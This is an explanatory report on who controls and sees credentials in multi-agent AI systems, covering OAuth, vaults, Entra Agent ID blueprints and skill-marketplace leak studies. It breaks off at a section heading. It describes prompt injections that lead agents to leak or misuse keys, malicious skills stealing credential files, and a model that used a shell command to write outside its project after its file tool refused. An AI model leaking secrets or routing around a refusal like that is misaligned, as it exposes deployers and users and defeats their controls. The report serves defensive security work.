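# Who controls and who can see the credentials used by multi-agent AI systems

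## Who are the parties, and what does it mean to control a credential?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks in other computer systems, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or paying an invoice. To use those systems, the agent must present a credential, which is any data that lets its holder act on a system, such as a password, an API key, an access token or a certificate. An organisation that uses agents therefore has to supply them with credentials, and it rarely does this alone. One company may have written the agent while another runs it, and a third usually provides the mailbox or bank account that the agent uses. Each company has some control over the credentials and sees part of what happens with them. It is harder to work out who controls and sees what when several agents pass work to one another.

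### Agents and the parties around them

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, define agents as hybrids of traditional software and AI models. The language model only produces text. To act, it depends on tools, which are functions such as "read file" or "send email" that ordinary software runs for it. The software gives the model a task and a list of tools, and the model writes the name of a tool and the values to use with it. The software then runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model produces a final answer. If "send email" contacts a mail service, the software has to attach a credential that the service accepts, which the model may or may not have seen.

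In a multi-agent system, several specialised agents work on a task together, and the text one agent writes becomes instructions or data for the next. Programmers of traditional software mostly fix the order of steps in advance, but Kim and colleagues point out that agents can choose their workflow while they run, depending on the task and on what they read along the way. So whoever gives an agent a credential usually can't list beforehand the requests the agent will make with it.

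Six kinds of party take part:

- The builder writes the agent or a part of it, including frameworks, add-on skills and the servers that offer tools.
- The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to work, for its own purposes or for its users.
- The model provider operates the language model.
- The runtime provider owns the infrastructure that runs the agent loop, the sandbox (a closed-off environment for the agent's code) or the credential store.
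- The resource service is the outside system that a credential opens, such as a mailbox, a code host or a bank's payment interface.
- The end user is the person who gives the agent its task or on whose behalf it acts.

One company can fill several of these roles. (Statutes sometimes define "provider" and "deployer" differently.) According to Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, the bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its in-house platform, Eliza. BNY is therefore the builder, the deployer and the platform operator. A model company that also hosts agents is both model provider and runtime provider. Several firms often share the builder's role, because an agent's designer can add tools that other firms wrote.

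Hsu and colleagues argue that anyone assessing an agent should look at the whole deployment, meaning the model together with its tools, hosting and credentials, and not just the product. In their example, a product that runs in a test environment with read-only credentials poses a different risk once it has live credentials. For multi-agent systems, they also propose that the deployer record which agent may delegate what, and how credentials pass between agents. Their paper is a working draft about financial firms, but this part of the argument doesn't depend on finance.

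### What the credentials are

The simplest credential for a program is an API key, a long string that a service gives to a customer and that the customer's software sends with each request. The key works until someone cancels or replaces it.

Many services instead use OAuth 2.0, a standard created to address the problems with sharing passwords. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists these problems. An outside application that is given a user's password has to store it and gets far more access than it needs. The user can't revoke one application's access without changing the password for all of them, and a break-in at any one of them exposes everything the password protects.

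Under OAuth, the application gets its own credential. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to fetch her pictures from a photo-sharing site. She logs in to an authorization server trusted by the photo site and approves the request. The server then issues the printing service an access token, so the printing service never learns her password. In an agent system, the agent's software takes the place of the printing service. The resource service, which is the photo site in Hardt's example, may run the authorization server itself or rely on a separate identity provider, a company or department that manages logins for many services.

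Four terms from this family come up constantly:

- An access token stands for permission to do certain things for a certain time. The set of actions and data that it permits is its scope. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommend that access tokens last no more than an hour.
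- A refresh token lasts longer. The application sends it only to the authorization server, which returns a new access token.
- A client secret proves to the authorization server which application is asking. The developer gets it when registering the application there. Software that runs on a user's own device can't keep such a secret, since anyone with the device can extract it, and OAuth treats that software as a separate class of "public" clients.
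- A workload identity belongs to a running program, where a password belongs to a person. The infrastructure that starts the program vouches for it, typically with a short-lived certificate or signed token, so nobody has to paste a lasting secret into a settings file.

The word "secret" on its own means the confidential value inside a credential: the actual string of the key or token.

### Bearer tokens and proof of possession

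Most access tokens in use are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines these as tokens that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can. The holder doesn't have to prove anything else. A plain API key works the same way. If a copy of either ends up in a log file, anyone who reads the log has the same access as the agent.

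The alternative is to tie the token to a cryptographic key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues specify one way to do this in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. The application creates a public and private key pair and signs its request for a token with the private key. The authorization server issues a token that is valid only with that pair. The application then attaches a new signature to every request, covering the request's type and address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The resource service checks that the signature matches the key tied to the token, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

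Proof of possession makes stolen tokens useless to outsiders, but it doesn't prevent misuse by the software that legitimately holds the key. An attacker who gets code to run inside the application can use the private key to sign anything. Fett and colleagues treat this attack as out of scope because they see no feasible defence at that layer. An agent that follows a malicious instruction hidden in an email creates much the same problem, because its request carries a valid token and a valid signature.

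NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes how far current practice falls short of even this. They argue that companies deploying agents are repeating decades-old identity mistakes. People give agents their own logins, and afterwards no one can tell from the records whether the person or the agent acted, which is a serious problem when the action involves a payment or a medical file. Builders give agents long-lived API keys because that is the quickest way to get a prototype working. These keys don't prove who is calling, and NIST describes the access they give as broad and unscoped. That is the common case, although a service can limit a key on its own side. The keys then sit unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs.

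OAuth alone doesn't prevent an agent from having too much access, because a company can grant a token far too much scope. An agent that runs on an employee's computer under the employee's account can impersonate the employee and use everything the employee can. Asking a person to approve each step may not prevent misuse either, because people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading. An agent may even use an approval prompt to ask the user for a password.

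Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. They think companies can do much of this with existing standards: OAuth, DPoP and SPIFFE, which covers workload identities. Consumer services are harder, because a service may be unable to tell an agent using a borrowed password from the human who lent it. The post draws on public comments and conversations with industry and gives no figures, so it is good evidence of what specialists worry about but weak evidence of how common each practice is. The comments responded to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February 2026 concept paper in which NIST asked, among other things, how to issue, update and revoke keys for agents and whether an agent's identity should last only as long as its task. Fisher and Galluzzo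 partly answer the second question by saying that short-lived agents need equally short-lived credentials.

### Six powers over a credential

"Control" of a credential can mean any of six things, and different parties often have them.

Issuing means creating a credential that a service will accept. Anyone who holds the signing key can issue signed tokens. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe a case in which foreign attackers obtained a cloud vendor's signing key and used it to make their own tokens, so they didn't need to steal anyone else's. Because the vendor's systems also failed to check where that key was valid, the attackers could read government mailboxes, and they took more than 60,000 emails from a single agency.

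Holding a secret means having a copy of its value. Anyone with a copy of a bearer token can use it, so the number of copies matters as much as whose name is on the account.

The authorization server, the application and the resource owner share control over a credential's scope, but not equally. In OAuth, the server defines which scopes exist, the application requests some of them, and the resource owner approves or declines. The server may also ignore all or part of the request under its own policy. A deployer can't restrict its agent's credential to reading invoices unless the service offers a scope that narrow.

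Triggering use of a credential means causing a request to go out under it, which doesn't require having the secret. A model that calls the "send email" tool triggers the use of a mail token that may never have appeared in its context. Anyone whose text leads the model to call the tool also triggers that use indirectly.

A party's place in the system determines what it can observe about a credential's use. The resource service can log the requests that reach it. The runtime provider can record the trace, the sequence of prompts, outputs, tool calls and messages that led to those requests. Galluzzo and Regenscheid report that many real token compromises were detected only by studying account activity and the cloud provider's logs.

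Revoking a credential means making it stop working at the service or identity provider that accepts it, which deleting a copy doesn't do. Even the issuer can't always revoke a signed token immediately, because many services check it without contacting the issuer, so it may keep working until it expires. Short-lived access tokens reduce this delay, because once the issuer stops accepting the refresh token, access ends when the current access token expires.

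NIST's draft also shows how a cloud provider and its customer might split these duties. In its example for online software, the provider issues and signs tokens, runs the secret stores and keeps the infrastructure logs. The customer sets access policy, manages the secrets of its own applications and keeps the application logs, and both respond to incidents. This split is a reasonable starting point for agents, but it covers only two parties, and an agent system can easily involve five or six companies.

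### An insurer with three agents

A hypothetical insurer uses AI agents to settle claims for storm damage. A coordinator agent reads new claims in a claims handler's mailbox and works out what each one needs. A document agent looks up the policy and the repair invoices in an online archive. When a claim is in order, the coordinator asks a payment agent to pay it.

The insurer is the deployer, and its own developers built the coordinator. A software vendor built the document agent. Both run on another company's hosted runtime, and that company buys access to the language model from a model provider. A separate payment firm built the payment agent, runs it on its own servers and has the insurer's permission to pay from the claims account. The claims handler is the end user. The mail provider, the archive, the insurer's claims database and the bank are resource services. The payment firm is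 also a resource service from the coordinator's side, because the coordinator needs a credential to reach it.

Before the first claim arrives, the credentials stand as follows.

| Credential | What it opens | Issuer | Who holds the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime API key | Starting and configuring the two hosted agents | Runtime provider | Insurer |
| Model API keys, one for each runtime | Calls to the language model | Model provider | Runtime provider; payment firm |
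| Mailbox access token and refresh token | Reading and sending mail as the claims handler | Mail provider | Runtime provider, in its credential store |
| Mail client secret | Identifying the coordinator to the mail provider | Mail provider | Insurer; runtime provider, which needs it to renew the tokens |
| Archive API key | Reading and changing every file in the archive | Archive | Insurer; runtime provider; the document agent's sandbox |
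| Coordinator's workload identity | Reading and updating the claims database | Runtime provider | The coordinator's running process |
| Payment-request token | Sending payment requests to the payment agent | Payment firm | Runtime provider, in its credential store |
| Bank certificate and private key | Payments from the insurer's claims account | Bank | Payment firm |

The table omits the claims handler's mail password because she doesn't share it. She approved the coordinator's access on the mail provider's page, as in Hardt's printing example, and can withdraw that approval there. The archive key is the kind of credential that worries NIST because it is static, unscoped and present in three places. Anyone who copies it from one of those places can open the whole archive.

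The bank key is safer from theft, since only one firm has it and the bank accepts only payment orders signed with it. But the insurer, whose money is paid out with it, has never held the key and can't see the payment firm's records of how the agent uses it. The insurer can trigger a payment by having its coordinator send a message to an agent that another company built and runs.

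## What does the builder decide before the system is deployed?

The insurer's archive key is in the document agent's sandbox because the software vendor wrote the agent to look for it there. The insurer supplied the key but had no say in where the code would read it, whether the code would log it, or which other programs in the sandbox could read it. The insurer can ask the vendor for a different version or add its own protections around the agent, but otherwise it has to accept the vendor's decisions. The same is true of every framework, skill and tool server that becomes part of an agent.

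### Where the code reads its secrets

Builders can give a program a secret in several ways. They can write it into the source code, but then everyone who receives the code also receives the secret. The program can also read the secret from a settings file or from the command that starts it, though other programs on the same machine may be able to see that command. Builders very commonly use an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts.

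Environment variables suit builders because they work almost everywhere, whatever password store the customer uses. But unless someone filters them, a program receives all the variables of the program that started it, including keys for services it doesn't use.

Skills are packages of written instructions and scripts that people add to an agent, and many agent frameworks run them directly on the user's computer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, point out that an installed skill can then reach the environment variables, credential files and network connection of the program that runs it, without anyone approving its access to each credential. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning that a program inherits all the privileges of its host simply by running there. A skill that fetches weather forecasts can therefore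 read the user's cloud keys as easily as one that manages cloud servers. Chen and colleagues found an advertised weather skill that read the user's credential file and sent it to an attacker.

### How a debug line puts a secret in the model's context

Most of the leaks they found were accidents. Programmers often print values to check that a program works while they are writing it, and forget to remove those lines before publishing. In ordinary software the printed text appears on the programmer's screen or in a log file, but in an agent it is part of the result that goes back to the model, so a printed credential ends up in the model's context.

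A token printed into the agent's context stays there for later steps. If the agent then opens a web page with a hidden instruction to repeat the token or send it somewhere, an attacker could steal it without access to the user's files. The token also ends up in the trace, if the system keeps one. One skill for Google's office software printed both the access token and the refresh token.

To find out how common this is, Chen and colleagues took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a large marketplace for skills, in February 2026. They randomly sampled 17,022 of its 170,226 skills. They then searched the sample for keywords and analyzed the code and written instructions, which narrowed it to 3,156 skills that seemed to handle credentials in a risky way.

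The researchers then ran each of these skills in an isolated container with uniquely marked fake credentials, so they could trace any leak to the skill that caused it. They ran every skill three times on an ordinary task and three times with a malicious instruction planted in the material it processed. These tests left 1,427 suspicious skills. Three reviewers compared each skill's behavior with its documentation and cleared 907 skills that had used credentials only as declared and as their task required.

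The remaining 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, had 1,708 separate issues. The reviewers judged 83 of the skills malicious and attributed the issues in the other 437 to carelessness.

| Cause of accidental leaks | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Printed or logged output | 1,007 | 352 |
| Secrets written into code, documentation or settings | 249 | 107 |
| Secrets passed in commands or web addresses | 110 | 77 |
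| Leftover files, such as command histories | 5 | 5 |

Debug logging accounts for 73.5% of the 1,371 accidental issues, or 59% of all 1,708 issues. Chen and colleagues also report that 72% of the cases with secrets in the code showed signs of AI-assisted programming in their development history. That figure is hard to interpret without the rate for other skills, since so many programmers now use AI assistants.

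The researchers seem to overstate how easily attackers can exploit the leaks. They describe 466 of the 520 skills as leaking during normal execution, but in their own tests only 283 leaked in at least two of three ordinary runs. The other 237 leaked at most once in those runs and were included only because they exposed a credential when the researchers planted a malicious instruction. Planted instructions are still a realistic threat, but they require an attacker.

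Printed secrets may also be rarer elsewhere. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, examined all 48,682 skills in another registry, ClawHub. Their automated analysis flagged 433 skills with good evidence of a credential near a print command. They checked these by hand and found that only 22 printed a real secret. From a sample of weaker cases, they estimate that about 125 more do. Together these make up roughly 0.3% of the registry, compared with 2.1% of the SkillsMP sample.

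Part of the gap probably arises because Li, Guo and colleagues looked for these leaks by reading code. They note that running the skills also finds secrets that appear only at run time. Also, more than half of ClawHub's skills contain no executable code. A deployer's rate depends on which skills it installs, and neither percentage accounts for how many people use each skill.

Framework builders could prevent many of these leaks at once. Chen and colleagues want them to remove anything that looks like a credential from program output before it reaches the model, and want skill developers to scan their work for secrets before publishing it. Cleaning up afterwards works less well. Developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with secrets in the code after the researchers reported them, but the same secrets remained in more than 50 independent copies of the projects and stay usable until someone revokes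 them.

### What child processes and sub-agents inherit

Agents start other programs, and some start sub-agents to handle part of a task. The builder decides whether these programs and sub-agents get all the parent agent's credentials or only the ones they need.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests three coding agents that run on a developer's computer: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. "Ring 0" is the most privileged level of a processor, where the core of an operating system runs. The paper argues that coding agents now do the jobs of an operating system without its protections, so whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority.

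In one experiment, researchers had a sub-agent try to write a file outside the project folder. They tested three products in three permission modes each, with five runs per mode. In all 45 runs, the sub-agent could write the file if and only if its parent could. None of the products gave the sub-agent less authority by default. The experiment tested only file writes, but many credentials are stored in files, and a sub-agent with its parent's permissions should be able to reach the same ones.

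In another experiment, the researchers checked whether one program could read another's environment variables, which can hold secrets, when both ran under the same user account. It could under all three products. Operating systems commonly allow this, and the builders hadn't added a protection against it. Giving each agent in a multi-agent system its own key therefore achieves little if all the agents run under one account on one machine.

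The researchers then asked a real model to read such a secret. It printed the secret in all five runs in Codex CLI and in four out of five in Claude Code, but masked the value every time in Gemini CLI. The same model ran in all three products, and nothing in their code blocked the read, so the masking came only from the model's behavior. A deployer can't rely on that as it could on an enforced check. The samples are also small, and Li, Huang and colleagues note that five out of five is still compatible with a true rate of about 57%.

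### The case for local access

Builders have a good reason to let coding agents use the credentials already on a developer's computer. A coding agent is useful because it can do what the developer does, such as installing packages, running tests and pushing code to the company's repository, and some of these jobs need credentials. If builders shut off that access, users would have to arrange a new credential for each job. Many would probably paste a long-lived key into a settings file to get started, a practice NIST criticizes.

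Deployers can also isolate the agent themselves. All three products document a sandbox that the host computer enforces, and Codex CLI uses one in its default mode. The Ring-0 experiments isolated their agents well. Li, Huang and colleagues ran each agent in a fresh container with no route to the internet. They sent its requests to the model through a relay that kept the model API key outside the container, so the agent could use the key without having a copy. Some hosted vaults work on the same principle.

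A sandbox protects what is outside it, but it does not separate an agent from the skills and sub-agents that run inside it with the agent. Checks within the agent may cover one tool but not another. Gemini CLI's file tool refuses to write outside the project folder, but in all five runs with a real model, the model used a shell command to write a file there, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

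A deployer that wants real separation between agents can give each one its own container and only the credentials it needs. That takes work, and the deployer has to know that the agents would otherwise share credentials. I think the builders are right that local access is valuable, but every customer who hasn't looked into this gets whatever separation the builders set by default.

### Who registers the application

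The deployer or user supplied the credentials discussed so far. With OAuth, the builder may supply its own. Whoever registers the agent with the authorization server receives the client secret and decides which scopes the agent will request.

The insurer registered its own coordinator with the mail provider, so it has the client secret. If it had bought a finished coordinator, the vendor might have registered the software once for all its customers. The claims handler would then have approved an application whose secret the insurer had never held. She could refuse to approve it, but she couldn't make the software work with a narrower scope than it was written for.

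Arrangements like this are already common in business software. Microsoft's identity provider, Entra ID, gives each organisation a separate area called a tenant, which contains its users, applications and permissions. According to Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026), the vast majority of tenants that the firm reviews contain applications from another organisation's tenant. Most of these applications lack privileged administrative roles, but they often have extensive permissions to act without a signed-in user, and the customer has no direct control over how the other organisation secures them. These findings come from one firm's work with its own clients.

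### Entra Agent ID and its blueprints

Microsoft has extended this model to AI agents with a system called Entra Agent ID. It gives agents accounts of their own, as NIST's specialists recommend. As Microsoft describes it, the system is built around these objects:

- A blueprint is a template for one kind of agent. It holds the application's ID and credentials, names the publisher and lists the permissions that the agents need.
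- A blueprint principal represents the blueprint in a particular tenant. Entra creates one whenever a tenant adds the blueprint.
- An agent identity is the account of an individual agent. It has an identifier and permissions, but no credentials.
- An agent's user account is an optional extra for agents that need something only users can have, such as a mailbox.

An agent identity has no credential of its own, so it can't log in by itself. Microsoft explains that the blueprint obtains tokens for it, provided that a user or administrator has consented to the permissions. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) describes the two requests involved. In the first, the agent's software sends the blueprint's credential to Entra and names the agent identity it will use, and Entra returns an intermediate token. In the second, the software presents that token, and Entra returns an access token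 issued to the agent identity for the service the agent needs to reach.

The design prevents an attacker from taking over one agent by adding a password to its identity, because Entra doesn't accept credentials there. It also lets administrators set a single policy for all agents of the same kind. But anyone who has the blueprint's credential can access every one of those agents.

A company can make a blueprint for its own use, in which case it controls everything. It can also publish the blueprint to customers. A customer may acquire one quite casually: Microsoft explains that when employees first sign in to an outside vendor's agent, a consent page lets them add it to their employer's tenant. The publisher and the customer then divide control like this:

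| | Publisher | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint's credentials | Adds, replaces and protects them | Can't see or manage them |
| Permissions | Lists what the agent needs | Grants, refuses or withdraws them in its own tenant |
| Agent identities in the customer's tenant | Can create and remove them through the blueprint | Can disable them |

The customer can stop agents in its tenant without the publisher's help. According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, an administrator can disable a single agent identity, or disable the blueprint to stop all the agents made from it. The customer can also use a tenant-wide access policy to deny tokens to every agent identity at once, or delete the blueprint principal to remove the blueprint from its tenant.

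Some of these measures disrupt more than they are meant to. Microsoft warns that disabling agent identities can break agents that people are using, and that some of its own products may fail or fall back to accounts with weaker tracking. A customer that wants to stop employees from adding outside agents must also stop them from consenting to other applications, which blocks ordinary software. The newer version of the guide also describes a "Disable in all tenants" command. EntraDiff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, reports a warning that disabling a blueprint globally can make agents in other tenants fail, so a customer's agents may stop working because of a decision made in another tenant.

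The customer can't replace a blueprint secret that it suspects someone has stolen, or even see how many secrets there are. In a later post in its series, Datadog Security Labs explains that the customer can check its sign-in logs to see whether a blueprint has logged in with a plain secret, then ask the publisher to switch to something safer, such as a certificate. But the logs won't show a secret that an attacker has added and not yet used.

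### How far a compromised blueprint reaches

Datadog Security Labs found that anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can act as every agent identity made from it, in every tenant that uses it. A blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant, while an ordinary Entra application has one. A vendor with 40 customers could in principle have 10,000 agent identities made from one blueprint, each with whatever permissions its customer had granted.

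Those permissions limit the damage, but not always by much. Microsoft bars agents from many of the most powerful roles, including Global Administrator, but allows others, such as Exchange Administrator, which covers a company's mail system. In July 2026, Datadog Security Labs found that an agent identity could still receive permissions to change the login credentials of any user in the tenant.

Datadog sells monitoring for this kind of attack, so it has an interest in the subject. Still, the finding follows from the design Microsoft documents, and Datadog Security Labs demonstrated the move from one tenant to another in a test scenario. The finding concerns what an attacker could do and doesn't measure how often publishers lose control of their blueprints. As a precedent, Datadog cites the Midnight Blizzard incident, in which attackers compromised an application registered in one tenant and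 gained elevated privileges in another.

Datadog advises customers to ask whether they can create their own version of the blueprint, so that the credentials stay in their tenant. If they can't, they should treat any permission they give the agent as a permission given to the publisher.

If the insurer's archive accepted Entra tokens and the document agent's vendor offered a blueprint, the insurer could get rid of the archive key that is now stored in three places. It would then have to choose between the vendor's blueprint and its own. With the vendor's, it would depend on a credential that it can't see and that also gives access to the vendor's agents at other insurers. If it used its own, a break-in at the vendor's tenant wouldn't expose the credential, but the insurer would have to protect it, and the vendor would have to supply software that works with it.

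## What does the runtime provider hold and decide?

Even if the insurer made its own blueprint, its hosted agents would still need a way to use that blueprint's credential. The coordinator and the document agent run on another company's infrastructure, so the insurer would probably give the credential to that company, the runtime provider. The provider then stores the credential, sets many of the rules for its use and attaches it to the agents' requests.

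Anthropic's Managed Agents and OpenAI's Agents API are two such runtimes, both still in beta. OpenAI says the customer's application supplies the tasks and tools and chooses where the agent's code runs, while OpenAI runs the agent loop and keeps the session, a lasting record of one agent's work. OpenAI also provides the sandbox, unless the customer supplies one. Both companies document in detail how they handle credentials, but documentation can't show how well the protections withstand attacks.

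### Keeping secrets out of the sandbox

Anthropic's first design put the agent loop, the session record, the credentials and the model-written code in a single container. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an attacker who planted an instruction in the model's input only had to get the model to read its own environment. The attacker could then use the tokens found there to start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

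The engineers moved the tokens to where code in the sandbox can't reach them. They didn't want to rely on giving the agent narrowly scoped tokens, because that assumes the model can't do much with a limited token, and models keep getting more capable.

Anthropic does this in two ways. For code repositories, the runtime uses the repository's token to copy the code when the sandbox starts, and sets up Git, the version-control program, so the agent can upload changes later. The engineers write that the agent never handles the token, but they don't explain where the token is afterwards. For other services, the runtime uses a vault.

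### From the vault to the session

The deployer's application first creates a vault and sends the secret to the provider. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a vault as a collection of up to 20 credentials that belong to one end user. The insurer would create a vault for each claims handler.

Anthropic treats secret values as write-only, and OpenAI omits them when an application retrieves a credential. An employee who manages the vault can therefore see that it contains an archive key but can't copy the key. These limits don't restrict the provider in the same way, because its systems need the real value to make requests.

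Both vaults accept the same three types of credentials. Fixed tokens and OAuth tokens are for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. Environment variables suit command-line programs and code that contacts a service directly.

The application attaches vaults when it starts a session. According to Anthropic's *MCP connector*, the agent's definition lists the tool servers it uses but contains no secrets. The insurer can therefore define its coordinator once and start it with a different vault for each handler. Anthropic then looks for a credential whose server address matches the one in the definition. If several vaults have a match, it uses the first. OpenAI lets the deployer name the credential to use.

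Anthropic doesn't test a credential when the deployer stores it. A mistyped token causes an error only when a session tries to use it, and the session then continues without the tool that needed the token. If no credential matches, the runtime tries to connect without one.

Attaching a vault to a session lets every agent in the session use everything in the vault. A person with an API key that can start sessions could therefore attach the vault to their own session and use the mailbox without learning its token. This makes the insurer's runtime API key one of its most powerful credentials. OpenAI lets customers limit what an application key can do, with separate permissions for running sessions and for changing vaults. It also advises them to keep that key out of the sandbox.

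### What happens when a request leaves

With MCP servers, the request doesn't have to start in the sandbox. At Anthropic, the model's tool call goes to a proxy, a server that passes requests on. The proxy fetches the credential from the vault and contacts the outside service. Even the software that runs the agent loop doesn't receive the credential.

Environment variables need a different method, because the code that uses them runs inside the sandbox. Both companies use egress substitution, which replaces a placeholder with the real secret as the request leaves. If the insurer put its archive key in the vault, a request for a repair invoice would go like this:

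1. The runtime starts the sandbox with a variable named, say, `ARCHIVE_KEY`. It contains a meaningless string, the placeholder.
2. The document agent's code reads the variable and puts the string in the request, just as it would with a real key.
3. A proxy outside the sandbox checks whether the deployer approved the destination for this credential.
4. If so, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key and sends the request to the archive.

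A forgotten debug line in the document agent would now print the placeholder. This makes the most common kind of leak that Chen and colleagues found in agent skills much less dangerous. Docker, whose software many developers use to isolate programs, has adopted the same approach for agents. According to Docker's *Credentials*, a proxy on the host computer adds the stored secret, while the sandbox receives only a placeholder.

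The host check guards against deliberate theft. Suppose a hidden instruction in an invoice tells the agent to send its archive key to an attacker's website. If the sandbox can't reach that site, the request fails. Otherwise, Anthropic's proxy passes the placeholder along unchanged, and the attacker gets a useless string. Separate lists determine where the sandbox can connect and which of those hosts can receive a particular secret.

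Providers also differ in which part of the request the proxy changes. A web request has headers, which usually contain the key, and often a body, which contains the data being sent. OpenAI requires the placeholder to be in a header. Anthropic lets the deployer choose whether to replace it in the headers, the body or both, and the default is both.

Anthropic recommends limiting substitution to headers where possible, because agents often build the request body from the material they are working on. For example, the archive might let users attach notes to files. A malicious invoice could get the document agent to write the placeholder in a note. With body substitution on, the proxy would replace the placeholder with the real key, and anyone who could read the note could copy it. The host check wouldn't help, since the archive is an approved destination.

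### Renewing OAuth tokens

The provider can also keep OAuth credentials working after the access token expires. The deployer stores the refresh token, the address of the authorization server and, if that server requires one, the client secret. Anthropic and OpenAI use these to get new access tokens. OpenAI notes that the deployer's application must first obtain the user's consent.

The insurer's runtime provider can therefore renew its mailbox access for as long as the mail provider accepts the refresh token, even when the claims handler is on holiday.

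Anthropic doesn't let the deployer change the renewal address after creating the credential, so an intruder with permission to edit the credential can't redirect the refresh token to another server. When renewal fails, Anthropic can alert the deployer's application and offers a test to find out why. If the authorization server has rejected the refresh token, the user has to approve access again, but a temporary fault only requires a retry.

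### AWS gives the token to the agent

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, stores OAuth tokens, client secrets and API keys in a vault, and encrypts them with a key that either AWS or the customer manages, according to its *Features of AgentCore Identity*. An agent has to prove its workload identity to get a credential. According to AWS's *Obtain OAuth 2.0 access token*, an authorized agent then retrieves the token itself from the vault and uses it to call the outside service. A programmer can have AWS's software library retrieve the token by adding a short annotation to the code.

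AWS's vault releases a credential only to the combination of agent and user that originally obtained it, according to AWS's *AgentCore Identity terminology*. So the document agent couldn't fetch the coordinator's mailbox token, and a coordinator working for one claims handler couldn't fetch a token obtained for another handler. Customers can also write policies that limit which agents may use which sources of credentials, as AWS's *Scope down access to credential providers by workload identity* shows.

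The separation between users depends partly on the deployer. In the hosted runtime, the application that calls the agent supplies the user's ID or a signed token identifying the user, as AWS's *Step 3* explains. If the insurer's application sent the wrong handler's ID, I expect the vault would look up that handler's token.

AWS's *Manage credential providers with AgentCore Identity* presents the design as a way to keep refresh tokens and other lasting secrets away from agents. That fits OAuth, where the agent gets an access token and the vault keeps the refresh token. It is harder to reconcile with long-lived API keys, because AWS provides an operation for agents to retrieve them.

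The AWS design is more flexible because code that has the real token can use it however the service requires. But a debug statement can then print a working token, and a hidden instruction can get the agent to send it elsewhere.

### The deployer's settings and the provider's rules

The providers leave many decisions to the deployer but fix others for everyone.

| Runtime or vault | The deployer chooses | The provider fixes |
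|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Vaults for each session; approved hosts for each secret; headers, body or both; the sandbox's network access | A safety blocklist; which hosts count as package sources; substitution in outgoing requests only |
| OpenAI | Vaults for each session; approved hosts for each secret; the sandbox's network access | Substitution in headers only, over encrypted connections on two ports; exact host names without wildcards |
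| AWS | Which agents may fetch which credentials; who manages the encryption key | Proof of workload identity; a separate check of every request |

The provider's defaults matter a lot because many deployers will never change them. According to OpenAI, its sandboxes can connect to the internet unless the deployer restricts them. According to Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference*, environments created through the API have unrestricted access by default, while those created through Claude Studio have limited access.

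Anthropic recommends limited network access. Its *Cloud environment setup* warns that with an open network, anything in the sandbox can leave it, including any secrets the deployer has put there. By default, the agent's commands run without anyone's approval. Anthropic also doesn't want customers to rely on the model's good behavior, since an agent may try another way to reach a website that has blocked it.

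Limited access can still be wider than a deployer expects. Agents often need to download software packages, and one setting lets them reach 36 hosts for this purpose. Anthropic maintains the list and can change it, so the hosts a sandbox can reach may change without the deployer doing anything. The list includes the code-hosting sites GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, where anyone can open an account. An attacker controlling the document agent could try to upload customers' invoices there. The vault would still protect the archive key, provided the insurer had approved that key only for the archive.

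A deployer can also undo the vault's protection by putting a secret in an ordinary environment variable. OpenAI warns that the agent's code can read these variables, and its *Sandbox security* adds that a secret placed there is just as exposed if it was first fetched from a secrets manager. Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* describes a related gap in Google's platform. Customers can encrypt an agent's data with their own key, but that key doesn't cover environment variables, which get Google's default encryption.

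### Where substitution fails

Egress substitution works only if the client sends the secret itself. In safer schemes, such as AWS's SigV4, the client computes a signature from the secret and the details of each request, then sends the signature instead of the secret. In a sandbox, the client would compute the signature from the placeholder, so the service would reject it. The proxy can't fix this by swapping strings, because the placeholder isn't in the request.

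So substitution suits bearer credentials but not credentials that require the sender to prove it holds a key. With DPoP, for example, either the sandbox needs the private key or another service has to sign on the sandbox's behalf.

In such cases, OpenAI advises deployers to keep the credential in their own application and offer the operation to the agent as a tool. The agent calls the tool, and the application makes the request. This takes more programming, but it lets the deployer check each request before signing it.

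A smaller problem is that some programs check a key's format when they start, and Anthropic warns that they may reject the placeholder.

The most serious documented gap at Anthropic is that the proxy doesn't redact secrets in the replies that services send back. Many services require a client to exchange a lasting secret for a temporary session token, which it then uses for its work. The proxy protects the lasting secret in the outgoing request, but the session token arrives in the sandbox unredacted, where the agent's code can read it, print it into the model's context or send it elsewhere. The credential's list of approved hosts doesn't protect this token, because the sandbox has the actual value rather than a placeholder. Only the limits on the sandbox's network access can stop the token from leaving.

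Anthropic recommends that deployers make the exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault. This solves the problem, but if the token lasts only an hour, they have to build something that replaces it hourly.

The vault makes the key harder to steal but doesn't limit what the key permits. Even when substitution works, a hidden instruction could get the document agent to delete files from the archive, and the proxy would still attach the key to those requests.

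### Replacing a secret while agents are running

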